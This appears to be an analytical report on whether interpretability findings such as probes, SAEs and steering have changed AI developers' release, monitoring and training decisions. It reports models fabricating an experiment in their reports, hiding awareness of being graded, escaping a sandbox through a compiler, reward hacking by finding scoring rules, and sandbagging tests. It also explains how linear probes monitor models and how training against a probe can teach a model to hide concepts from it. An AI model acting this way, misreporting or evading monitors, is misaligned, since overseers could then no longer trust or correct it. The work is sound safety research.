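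The white-box evidence was therefore one of several reasons to trust the behavioural audit, and Anthropic might well have reached the same conclusion without it. In the launch announcement, Anthropic based its claim about alignment on the behavioural audit, in which Mythos 5 misbehaved about as rarely as Claude Opus 4.8.

The researchers found that, in some coding exercises during training, the model internally represented that somebody would grade its work without mentioning this in its text. When they suppressed those representations, the model earned less reward. Anthropic reports that it made no changes to training in direct response to concerns about this awareness. That may have been reasonable, because the effects were mostly on superficial style, such as flagging minor choices as judgement calls. Developers rarely disclose that a finding went unused, and more statements like Anthropic's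 would make uptake much easier to measure.

By September the white-box audit was much shorter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers it in about four pages and includes no steering test. An AI investigator compared transcripts with verbalized activations and looked for discrepancies. In one case, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The model had no way to run code, and the verbalized activations described it as inventing an experiment.

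The investigator's findings fell into ten patterns, including fabrication like this and unspoken awareness of being tested. Anthropic gives no rates for these patterns. It describes them as consistent with earlier models and not signs of significant misalignment, so they confirmed an existing view and led to no stated decision. The investigator mostly worked on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so it could better explain known problems but was unlikely to discover one in a conversation that looked fine.

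Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Lindsey highlighted Mythos 5.2's skill at reasoning without writing out its steps. That skill strengthens the argument for auditing models' internals, but it is not an example of interpretability changing a decision.

### Investigations of cybersecurity incidents

Incidents should give interpretability a better opportunity than routine audits do, because investigators want to know why a model acted, not just how often. Under the Payback Framework, the work by Lindsey's team on the 2026 cybersecurity incidents counts as adoption by practitioners. The next step would be for somebody to change something because of what the activations showed.

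The changes Anthropic has described had other causes. Anthropic acknowledges in the September card that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught the recent incidents. The company responded by looking harder for blind spots and adding measures to its behavioural audit, including one for attempts to escape from a sandbox (a closed test environment) and one for motivated reasoning.

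The September card also describes a milder incident. An outside partner was testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, but the model could send code to a compiler that ran outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model wrote code that retrieved files from outside the sandbox when compiled. The partner searched its earlier results, found that Fable 5 had done the same thing, and fixed the weakness.

Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity, saying that the models hadn't tried to hide what they were doing, hadn't altered anything outside the evaluation, hadn't used techniques such as faking credentials, and didn't seem to be searching for weaknesses. At least two of these claims are partly about intent, which activations might have helped to settle, but Anthropic supports them all with observed behaviour. Conclusive evidence that interpretability affected the rating would be a record that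 investigators first judged the act deliberate and then changed the rating after examining the model's internals. Neither Anthropic's published account nor the reports on OpenAI's July incident contain such a record.

### Decisions credited to other evidence

Developers can be clear about their reasons when evidence other than interpretability findings changes a decision. Anthropic chose not to make Mythos Preview generally available, largely, it says, because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic instead gave a small number of partners access for defensive work. It says its safety framework did not require it to restrict access.

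Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by essentially every available measure, so the alignment audit, including its 30 pages on the model's internals, was not the main obstacle to a general release. A model with the same internal findings but weaker hacking skills might have been generally released.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the stated reason clearly concerns things that models had done. The change is a little hard to date from system cards alone, because the summary of the June card had already described alignment risk as "low".

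In the third example, Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks, both of which testers can observe in a model's behaviour.

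| Decision in 2026 | Main evidence the developer gave | White-box evidence the developer mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic opens Mythos Preview to internal use | About a dozen quick assessments | One assessment used steering |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from general release | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | None as a reason |
| Anthropic describes Fable 5 as well aligned at launch | Automated behavioural audit | One of four reasons for trusting its tests |
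| Anthropic raises its alignment risk rating | Incidents in cybersecurity evaluations | None as a reason |
| Anthropic removes some computer-use exercises from later training | Review of exercises that rewarded guessing credentials | None as a reason |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests | None reported |

The developer went ahead in every decision in the table where white-box evidence appears. The table's decisions to stop, restrict or remove something rested on capabilities, incidents, behavioural tests or training data. One explanation is that these other kinds of evidence are easier to act on. Whether a model can break into a web browser has a yes-or-no answer, whereas the white-box results were mostly matters of degree and came from tools that their users warned could be misleading.

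Another explanation is that reassuring results leave less evidence of their influence. If steering had shown that Mythos Preview became dangerous once it stopped suspecting a test, Anthropic might have kept it away from internal systems, and the case would now be widely cited. The test is just as valuable when the result is negative. A fair count of uptake should therefore include tests that could have stopped a release, provided that the developer said beforehand what result would stop it. Anthropic's published accounts of these audits don't include such a commitment.

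The main 2025 safety documents from the other leading developers contain no white-box audit comparable to Anthropic's analysis of activations. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI looked for deception by monitoring the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had the abilities it would need to deceive its developers by giving it tasks in stealth and situational awareness. Staff at both companies may still have examined activations. DeepMind published its investigation of Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown as research, not in a model card, and a company can use a probe in its products without describing it in a pre-release audit.

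## Case studies of monitoring and training

Interpretability methods are better established in monitoring than in release decisions. Google DeepMind and Anthropic report using probes to check the public's conversations with their models, and OpenAI uses them on its internal traffic. The probes on the public's conversations are mainly meant to detect misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks, and not models with aims of their own.

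### How a probe monitors a live model

Each layer of a language model produces several thousand activations for every token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by its own weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The monitoring system then combines the scores of all the tokens, for example by averaging them or by taking the highest value of a running average. If the combined score passes a threshold, the system blocks the request or sends it for a closer check.

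The probe adds little computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

The closer check is necessary because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and its probe flags 0.7% of harmless prompts and misses 9% of attacks. It will flag 91 attacks and about 7,000 harmless prompts. Blocking everything it flags would block about 77 harmless prompts for every attack. If a language model reviews the flagged prompts instead, it reads about 7,100 prompts rather than a million.

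Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. Anthropic's version escalates every exchange that scores above one threshold. Google DeepMind tested a version with two thresholds. It uses the probe's result when the score is very low or very high, and sends exchanges with scores in between to a language model.

### What developers have deployed

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is Google DeepMind's main public account of its work on probes. The team trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to separate from legitimate security work, and prompts to Gemini can be a million tokens long. A probe that averages over the whole prompt almost always misses a harmful sentence attached to a large codebase, because the harmless tokens dilute the score. The team's selected probe instead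 averages over ten-token windows and uses the highest average.

| Test prompts | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests: false alarms | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions: false alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks: missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts: missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
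| Attacks built up over several turns: missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model disguised as a story: missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. Its overall error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. None of these methods did much to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

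Kramár and colleagues report that their findings "directly informed" the deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. However, the error rates come from test sets, and the deployed probes may differ from the ones in the table.

Anthropic's system screens exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from all layers while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers and escalates suspicious exchanges to a classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier, so the probe influences which answers Claude may give as well as which exchanges the classifier reviews.

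Over a month of production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design in which a language model checked every exchange. Cunningham and colleagues say the system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, but these figures come from a shadow deployment. In a shadow deployment, a system normally processes real traffic without acting on it. The figures therefore measure how often the system would have refused, but not how users or attackers responded.

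The savings are clearer than any gain in security. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability, while the previous generation of classifiers had 13 in 695,000 attempts. At the old rate, the testers would have been expected to find about 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

Both companies have probably extended this work to newer models. Fortune's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks* reports that Anthropic was deploying probes with Claude Opus 4.6 to flag misuse in real time. OpenAI also uses probes to look for misbehaviour by the models themselves. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), activation probes are the lowest layer of its internal monitoring. Above them, in order, are a model that reviews the activity, an AI agent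 that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing (2025) had earlier tried to improve on the standard probe, a logistic regression on one layer of the model, in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*.

Reflection AI, another developer, has some of the best test results. Its probe for cyber misuse has about 350,000 parameters and uses information from earlier in a conversation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe flagged 93.1% of harmful passages in unfamiliar transcripts of AI agents at work, while a language model that read the text flagged 72.7%. With one extra graphics processor, the probe slowed the company's Beam model by only 0.6%. The comparison allowed each monitor to flag up to 5%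 of a set of difficult but harmless transcripts. A company that refused 5% of legitimate work would lose customers, so this probe would also need a closer check behind it.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also monitored conversations using "self-assessment", which Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Like probes, this saves money by reusing the model's own computation, since the processed conversation is still in memory. With a false alarm rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Anthropic was already using probes by then, though they may not have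 covered that kind of misuse. Self-assessment gives reviewers a sentence explaining each flag, and it doesn't require anyone to interpret an activation.

### Monitoring a model during training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high reward. A model that earns reward through an unintended shortcut, such as reading the answer key, is reward hacking, and training strengthens the shortcut too. Finding such episodes early lets developers fix the task before the model learns the shortcut.

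While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored activations on a large scale for the first time. Researchers listed concepts, including deception, reward hacking and distress, and identified SAE features that matched them. They regularly sampled transcripts from training, recorded the highest activation of the features, and flagged transcripts that would have been in the top 1% of a reference set. This kind of threshold produces many false alarms. Applied separately to 50 unrelated features, it would flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts at least once. Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the pipeline removed groups where, for example, the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

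In one flagged episode, the model searched its file system and found the scoring rules while a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, a bug had left the model without the tool it needed to delete some files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt and shame became active. The workaround was a valid solution, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions it internally represents as moral.

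The training fixes that Anthropic credits to this monitoring are probably the best public evidence that SAEs have changed how a developer trained a production model. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many problems it mitigated or whether text-only monitors had missed them. Someone reading the transcripts could have noticed both the search for scoring rules and the emptied files, so the SAEs may have made little difference. The activations might still have helped staff decide which of a huge number of transcripts to read.

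Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, has proposed similar monitoring for every training run. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks. The researchers compared simple synthetic examples of code to find a direction in the activations that accompanies reward hacking. To check what the direction represented, they looked at the internet texts that activated it most, which included passages about Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. Goodfire says its probes catch cases that language models reading the chain of thought miss.

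These figures come from a vendor, though a full paper accompanies them. The rates are high partly because Goodfire defines reward hacking broadly, to include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. A model can do both and still solve the problem honestly. Goodfire also ran its tests on finished models. It suggests that developers could pause a training run or repair a task when a probe detects cheating, but it was still researching whether this would reduce the cheating.

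### Tracing behaviour back to training data

Interpretability could also help developers correct their training data. Goodfire tried this on Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, which publishes the model's data, training recipes and intermediate versions. Goodfire studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other. This stage had made Olmo more capable but also more likely to comply with harmful requests, for instance when a user presented them as fiction.

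Ai2 reports that Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs where the preferred response encouraged the model to comply with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. The researchers then changed the data and measured whether the model became safer without losing its other gains. They could also predict a dataset's effects before a full training run. They predicted, for example, that Olmo would become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behavior nobody would have thought to test for.

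This work also comes with a paper, and outsiders can repeat the work because Ai2's materials are public. It is closer to a usable repair than most interpretability research, because an engineer can delete or reverse a bad training example. But these were experiments on a published pipeline, and they aren't evidence that Ai2 has changed how it trains Olmo. Ai2 also has an interest in the result, which it presents as an argument for open models.

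### Persona vectors and persona features

Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that represent personality traits. Researchers find them by prompting a model to act with different personalities and comparing the activations. In the Mythos Preview audit, Anthropic found that steering the model towards "cautious" or "perfectionist" made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. The vectors linked to rigour were also more active after training than before. Anthropic used the vectors here to understand how training had changed the model, not to guide the training.

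In 2025, OpenAI used SAEs on GPT-4o to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model to give wrong answers on one narrow subject makes it behave unethically on many others. The researchers found "misaligned persona" features that became more active in the affected models. Monitoring these features could let a developer notice the problem before it showed up in the outputs. But the remedy the researchers tested was ordinary fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples, which does not require knowing that the features exist.

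There is no clear public evidence that persona vectors or persona features have been used in a production training run. They may have changed how staff think about training, especially through the idea that a narrow flaw in the data can shift a model's whole character. This conceptual use would leave little trace in a system card.

### The objection to training against a probe

Once a probe can detect cheating, an obvious next step is to lower the model's reward whenever the probe activates. Many researchers think this is dangerous. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains why, using a three-neuron model that represents cats as the activations [0.8, 0, 0.35]. If a probe uses the same numbers as its weights, its score when the model represents cats is 0.8² + 0.35², or about 0.76.

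If training penalises that score, it also rewards keeping the cat concept, because the concept helps the model predict text about cats. The model can satisfy both pressures by moving the concept to, say, [0, 0.9, 0.1]. The old probe's score then falls to 0.35 × 0.1, or about 0.04, although the model represents cats as strongly as before. The problem is worse when the concept is cheating, because a model that cheats undetected earns the task reward and avoids the penalty.

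As early as 2016, Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* suggested training a model so that some layers became less useful to probes, and noted that the probes would then influence the model rather than only measure it. The closest practical evidence comes from written reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for "bad thoughts" in their chain of thought did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made the models hide their intent. Activations may be harder to disguise than text, but training against probes creates the same incentive to disguise them.

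The usual safeguard is to keep the probe's score out of the reward. Anthropic says it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, and Goodfire's proposals to pause runs and repair tasks follow the same principle. If engineers fix a broken test, honest work becomes the easiest way to earn the reward, and training doesn't favour a model that hides its cheating from the probe.

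This greatly reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it. If a developer keeps adjusting the training until the probe stops raising alarms, it may choose a version of the model that the probe can't read. The risk seems reasonable because a few human decisions exert far less pressure than millions of automatic updates. Developers can also check the final model with a second probe that they didn't use in these decisions. Misuse probes largely avoid the problem. Reflection AI, for example, trained its probe on a frozen model, so nothing in that process taught the model to evade it. Users may still try to evade the probe, but they can influence activations only through the prompt.

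### What production probes owe to interpretability

The cases differ in how far they have got and in what they are based on.

| Case | Furthest stage supported by public evidence | Research it descends from |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse probes for Gemini | Part of a routine process | Linear probes; methods from text classification |
| Probe and classifier for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Part of a routine process | Linear probes; Anthropic's earlier text classifiers |
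| OpenAI's internal monitoring | Part of a routine process | Linear probes |
| Reflection AI's cyber probe | Tried on the company's own model | Linear probes; recurrent networks |
| SAE monitoring of Mythos Preview's training | Changed a decision, according to Anthropic | Sparse autoencoders |
| Goodfire's reward-hacking probes | Tried on models in public use | Linear probes; differences between average activations |
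| Goodfire's work on Olmo | Tried on a public model's training data | Methods for linking behaviour to training examples |
| Persona vectors | Tried on a production model, in an audit | Steering; differences between average activations |
| OpenAI's persona features | Tried on a production model | Sparse autoencoders; work on emergent misalignment |

The production probes became good enough to use mostly through ordinary classifier engineering. Kramár and colleagues gained most from changing how the probe combines scores across a prompt, and they note that taking the highest score over short windows was already well established in text classification. Cascades also have a long history in machine learning. Cunningham and colleagues reduced false alarms by averaging scores over neighbouring tokens and concentrating training on the tokens with the highest harm scores. They also used a text classifier's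 outputs to label their probe's training data, though labels from their usual pipeline worked about as well.

These probes are not mechanistic by Barez and colleagues' standard, because neither team needed to know how the model represents harm or whether it uses the direction that the probe reads. The oldest work on linear probes that both teams cite, Alain and Bengio's study of image classifiers, predates the mechanistic label.

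Still, the probes benefited from the study of model internals. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining their probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers, because the scores of the probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers. Anthropic had earlier built a probe for the model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024, using only the model's activations on one question, "Are you doing something dangerous?", followed by "yes" or "no". The probe's success depends on the model having a general internal representation that such a simple contrast can find, which is much closer to an interpretability finding than to routine classifier training.

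Interpretability research may have contributed to Gemini's probes mainly through its people, including Nanda, who co-authored the Gemini work. Without that research community, Google could still have trained a logistic regression on Gemini's activations, but it might have been slower to try. The SAE monitoring of Mythos Preview is different because Anthropic chose features by their apparent meaning, and ordinary classifier training doesn't supply such features.

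## Whether simpler methods would have led to the same decisions

A developer can steer a model in every audit without the results changing any of its decisions. To test whether they did, someone would have to make the same decision with and without the white-box result, and no developer appears to have published such a comparison for a real release. Researchers can come fairly close with an auditing game, in which they plant a flaw in a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and count how often the auditors find it with and without a given tool.

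### Uplift

Uplift is how much a tool improves an auditor's success compared with the same auditor working without it. Suppose researchers plant a different flaw in each of 20 models, and auditors who can only chat with the models find 8 of them. The researchers then repeat the audits with new auditors who also have one tool. Here are invented results for three tools.

| Tool | Found with and without it | Found only with it | Found only without it | Never found | Uplift |
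|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 25 points |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

With tool A, auditors find 13 flaws (65%) instead of 8 (40%). Every auditor also uses tool B, and every audit report might include a page of its output, but it never changes a verdict. Tool B would count as part of a routine process on the stages of uptake, even though its counterfactual effect is zero. Tool C has no net uplift either, but it changes eight verdicts, four for the better and four for the worse. An auditor who knew which kinds of flaw suit tool C could still benefit from using it.

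Uplift also depends on what the auditors already have. Suppose a program that writes hundreds of varied prompts would let them find 14 flaws, including all 13 they find with tool A. Tool A would then give 25 points of uplift to auditors without the program, but possibly none to auditors who have it. Orgad and colleagues call it "grading on a curve" when researchers leave such alternatives out of a comparison.

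### What auditors found in the games

The best-known auditing game is the planted-flaw exercise that Amodei cited in 2025. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from the automated scorer used in training, even where the scoring was flawed, and to conceal this aim. Three teams of auditors could examine the model's weights and training data, while a fourth could only exchange messages with it. Only the fourth team failed to find the hidden aim (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*).

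The successful teams used SAEs but also read the training data, so their success is weaker evidence for white-box access than it appears. In a later online discussion, Marks wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, had turned out to be a good baseline in the game, and concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than the researchers had realised. Only one team was in the restricted condition, so skill or luck could also explain some of the difference.

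Games with human teams are expensive, and nobody can play the same one twice. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with four versions for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations, or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. The agent investigates a model and submits ten guesses, and a second AI checks whether any of them is right. The agent audited every model 16 times with chat alone and 16 times with each of 12 extra tools.

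With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Each used another AI to write many varied prompts, such as unfinished pieces of text for the model to continue, and showed the agent all the results. When the agent had to write these prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often didn't write any. In two thirds of the audits that offered the text-completion tool, the agent never used it.

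The average effect of the five white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change from adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

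A tool can do harm by wasting the agent's time. Steering the models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. Petri, a black-box program that runs its own test conversations, had mixed results, like the invented tool C. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

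SAEs did help with some models. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In the version that was easiest to audit, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts with chat, 8 of 16 with SAEs and 15 of 16 with the better black-box tools. An auditor who already had those black-box tools would therefore have had little to gain from SAEs.

Some of the failures came from the agent rather than the tool. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE tool showed the agent a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor might have got more from the same tool. The scoring was also generous, since an agent could submit nine wrong guesses and still succeed. If a real audit raised nine false alarms for every true one, the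 people who had to act on it would soon stop trusting it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, when a model hides its true abilities in a test. False alarms counted as errors. One team prepared five models. Two deliberately did badly on certain tests, while the other three performed honestly but had odd habits that might look suspicious. The auditors had 160 person-hours, in which they could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes for deception. They caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest ones. They would have classified more models correctly by calling all five honest.

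The probes indicated deception in a sandbagging model across many tests, so they worked better on that model than the black-box methods did. But they also raised false alarms about honest models, and the auditors had trouble knowing when to trust them.

The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and got two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer to a test restored every sandbagging model's full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it removed sandbagging more reliably than it detected it. That would be enough for many decisions. A developer who wants to know how dangerous a model's abilities are could train it briefly, test it again and act on the higher score, without finding out whether it had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that their models may have been easier to restore than one that sandbags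 for reasons of its own. They also had only one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often any method works.

### Comparisons with plain baselines

Auditing games take a lot of work, so most comparisons test a single skill. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differ from the training examples. The probes performed very well and needed little compute. Partly because of these results, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, months before its wider change of strategy.

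Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using something close to an uplift test. They tested whether adding SAE-based classifiers to a set of ordinary ones improved the combined result. SAEs did better on a few individual datasets, but no combination that included them was consistently better than the baselines alone. Promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline, according to their blog post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, so they would have published a positive result if they had stopped looking sooner.

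Researchers disagree about what SAEs losing to a probe means for interpretability. Marks argued that a probe should count as a non-interpretability baseline if researchers use it only as a classifier and do nothing with the direction it finds. On that view, DeepMind's result counts against interpretability generally, and most of the probes now in production don't count in its favour. Marks also thought the task was a poor test of SAEs, because even a perfect breakdown of a model's activations might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. A DeepMind researcher replied that the decision rested on several failed applications and on known defects in SAEs. The researcher added that finding uses for SAEs should not have been so hard if they were as good as people had hoped.

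Marks expects interpretability to be most useful where nobody has data that isolates the unwanted reasoning. Marks had earlier used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any examples labelled for gender, but simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Another participant doubted that data isolating the unwanted reasoning would often be missing if people put as much effort into making it as they would otherwise put into interpretability.

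*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It tested how well each method could detect a concept in text and how well it could steer a model to include the concept in its answers. The test covered 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For steering, an AI judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method gets no credit for an answer that includes the concept but is incoherent or ignores the instruction.

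| Method | Detection (AUROC, 50% is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 92.9% | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 94.2% | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 94.0% | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 91.4% | Not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 69.5% | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 91.7% | 0.157 |

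Counting words was much better at detection than using labelled SAE features. Choosing features with labelled examples, rather than by labels that other AI models had written, brought SAEs nearly level with the other methods at detection, so the labels caused much of the problem. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues also introduced a method that learns both detection and steering from labelled examples. It scored 0.543 on steering, which suggests that steering can work much better than it does with SAEs.

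Later work has partly restored the case for SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features by matching them with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each feature. SAEs then steered almost as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though still not as well as prompting. The comparison slightly favours SAEs because the new labels are simpler and the prompting scores rose too. But SAEs nearly matched prompting when scored only on whether the answers included the concept, so easier labels can't explain the whole gain. Jørgensen and Hansen still call steering a form of "controlled" damage to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

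Better labels can't help with features that an SAE doesn't recover. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

None of this is very informative about steering in Anthropic's audits. AxBench tests whether a method can make a model bring up a topic, which developers train models to do when asked. An auditor who wants a model to stop suspecting a test has a different problem, because a prompt insisting that the situation is real could easily make the model more suspicious. For these audits, it would be fairer to compare steering with using more realistic test scenarios.

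### How a planted flaw affects the result

Auditing games are useful only if planted flaws resemble the ones that models pick up by accident. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026) by planting each of three harmless quirks in different ways: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. The team trained 61 models using seven methods. Six methods added the quirk to a finished model, as most researchers do. The seventh added it to the data for one stage of the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how a real flaw would arise.

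A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch. The researchers therefore adjusted the training until nearly all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often, which Sheshadri and colleagues had not done. Any remaining difference in how easily white-box tools could find the quirk had to come mainly from how it was trained into the model.

One of the tools was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8% of the time when the quirk had been part of normal training. The researchers also made 96 "students", which learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. The oracle led to the right quirk 16.3% of the time for students of trained models. Students may be hard to read because they learn from another model's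 ordinary output, which lacks the unnatural style of text written to plant a quirk.

No simple correction seems possible, because the ranking of training methods changed across quirks and between the two base models. Even diluting the training data with unrelated text, which people had expected to hide a quirk, made the activation oracle less accurate in only two of eight comparisons. It made the oracle more accurate in two others and made little difference in the remaining four. The tools also worked best when they could compare a model with a version from before it had the quirk, which an auditor of a new frontier model often doesn't have.

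These models were very small, with about a billion parameters, and the submarine flaw was harmless. Larger models with dangerous flaws might give different results. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many ways and putting little weight on any one of them. That seems right, and it applies to encouraging results too. The game by Marks and colleagues used only one model, so its result might have been different with another.

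### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used no planted flaws in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). They ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator pick out surprising behaviour. The investigator then edited the prompt to see which changes stopped the behaviour.

For example, when Google's Gemma 3 27B explained code that calls randomNum(10, 2), it got the range of possible results wrong in 26 of 30 answers. The names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 answers after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

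These experiments supply questions with known answers. A second AI, the predictor, reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers compared predictors that saw only the conversation with predictors that could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations. These were an activation oracle, a tool that described activations in words (much like the verbalizer in Anthropic's audits), and a tool that listed active SAE features. The table gives the predictors' AUROC on 1,294 questions about Gemma.

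| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Descriptions in words | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.9% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 78.4% | 65.4% | 74.6% |

No tool helped, and two made Gemini perform much worse. The researchers tried more tool calls, better instructions and a second target model, and had Claude Fable 5 optimise the set-up overnight, but the tools still didn't help.

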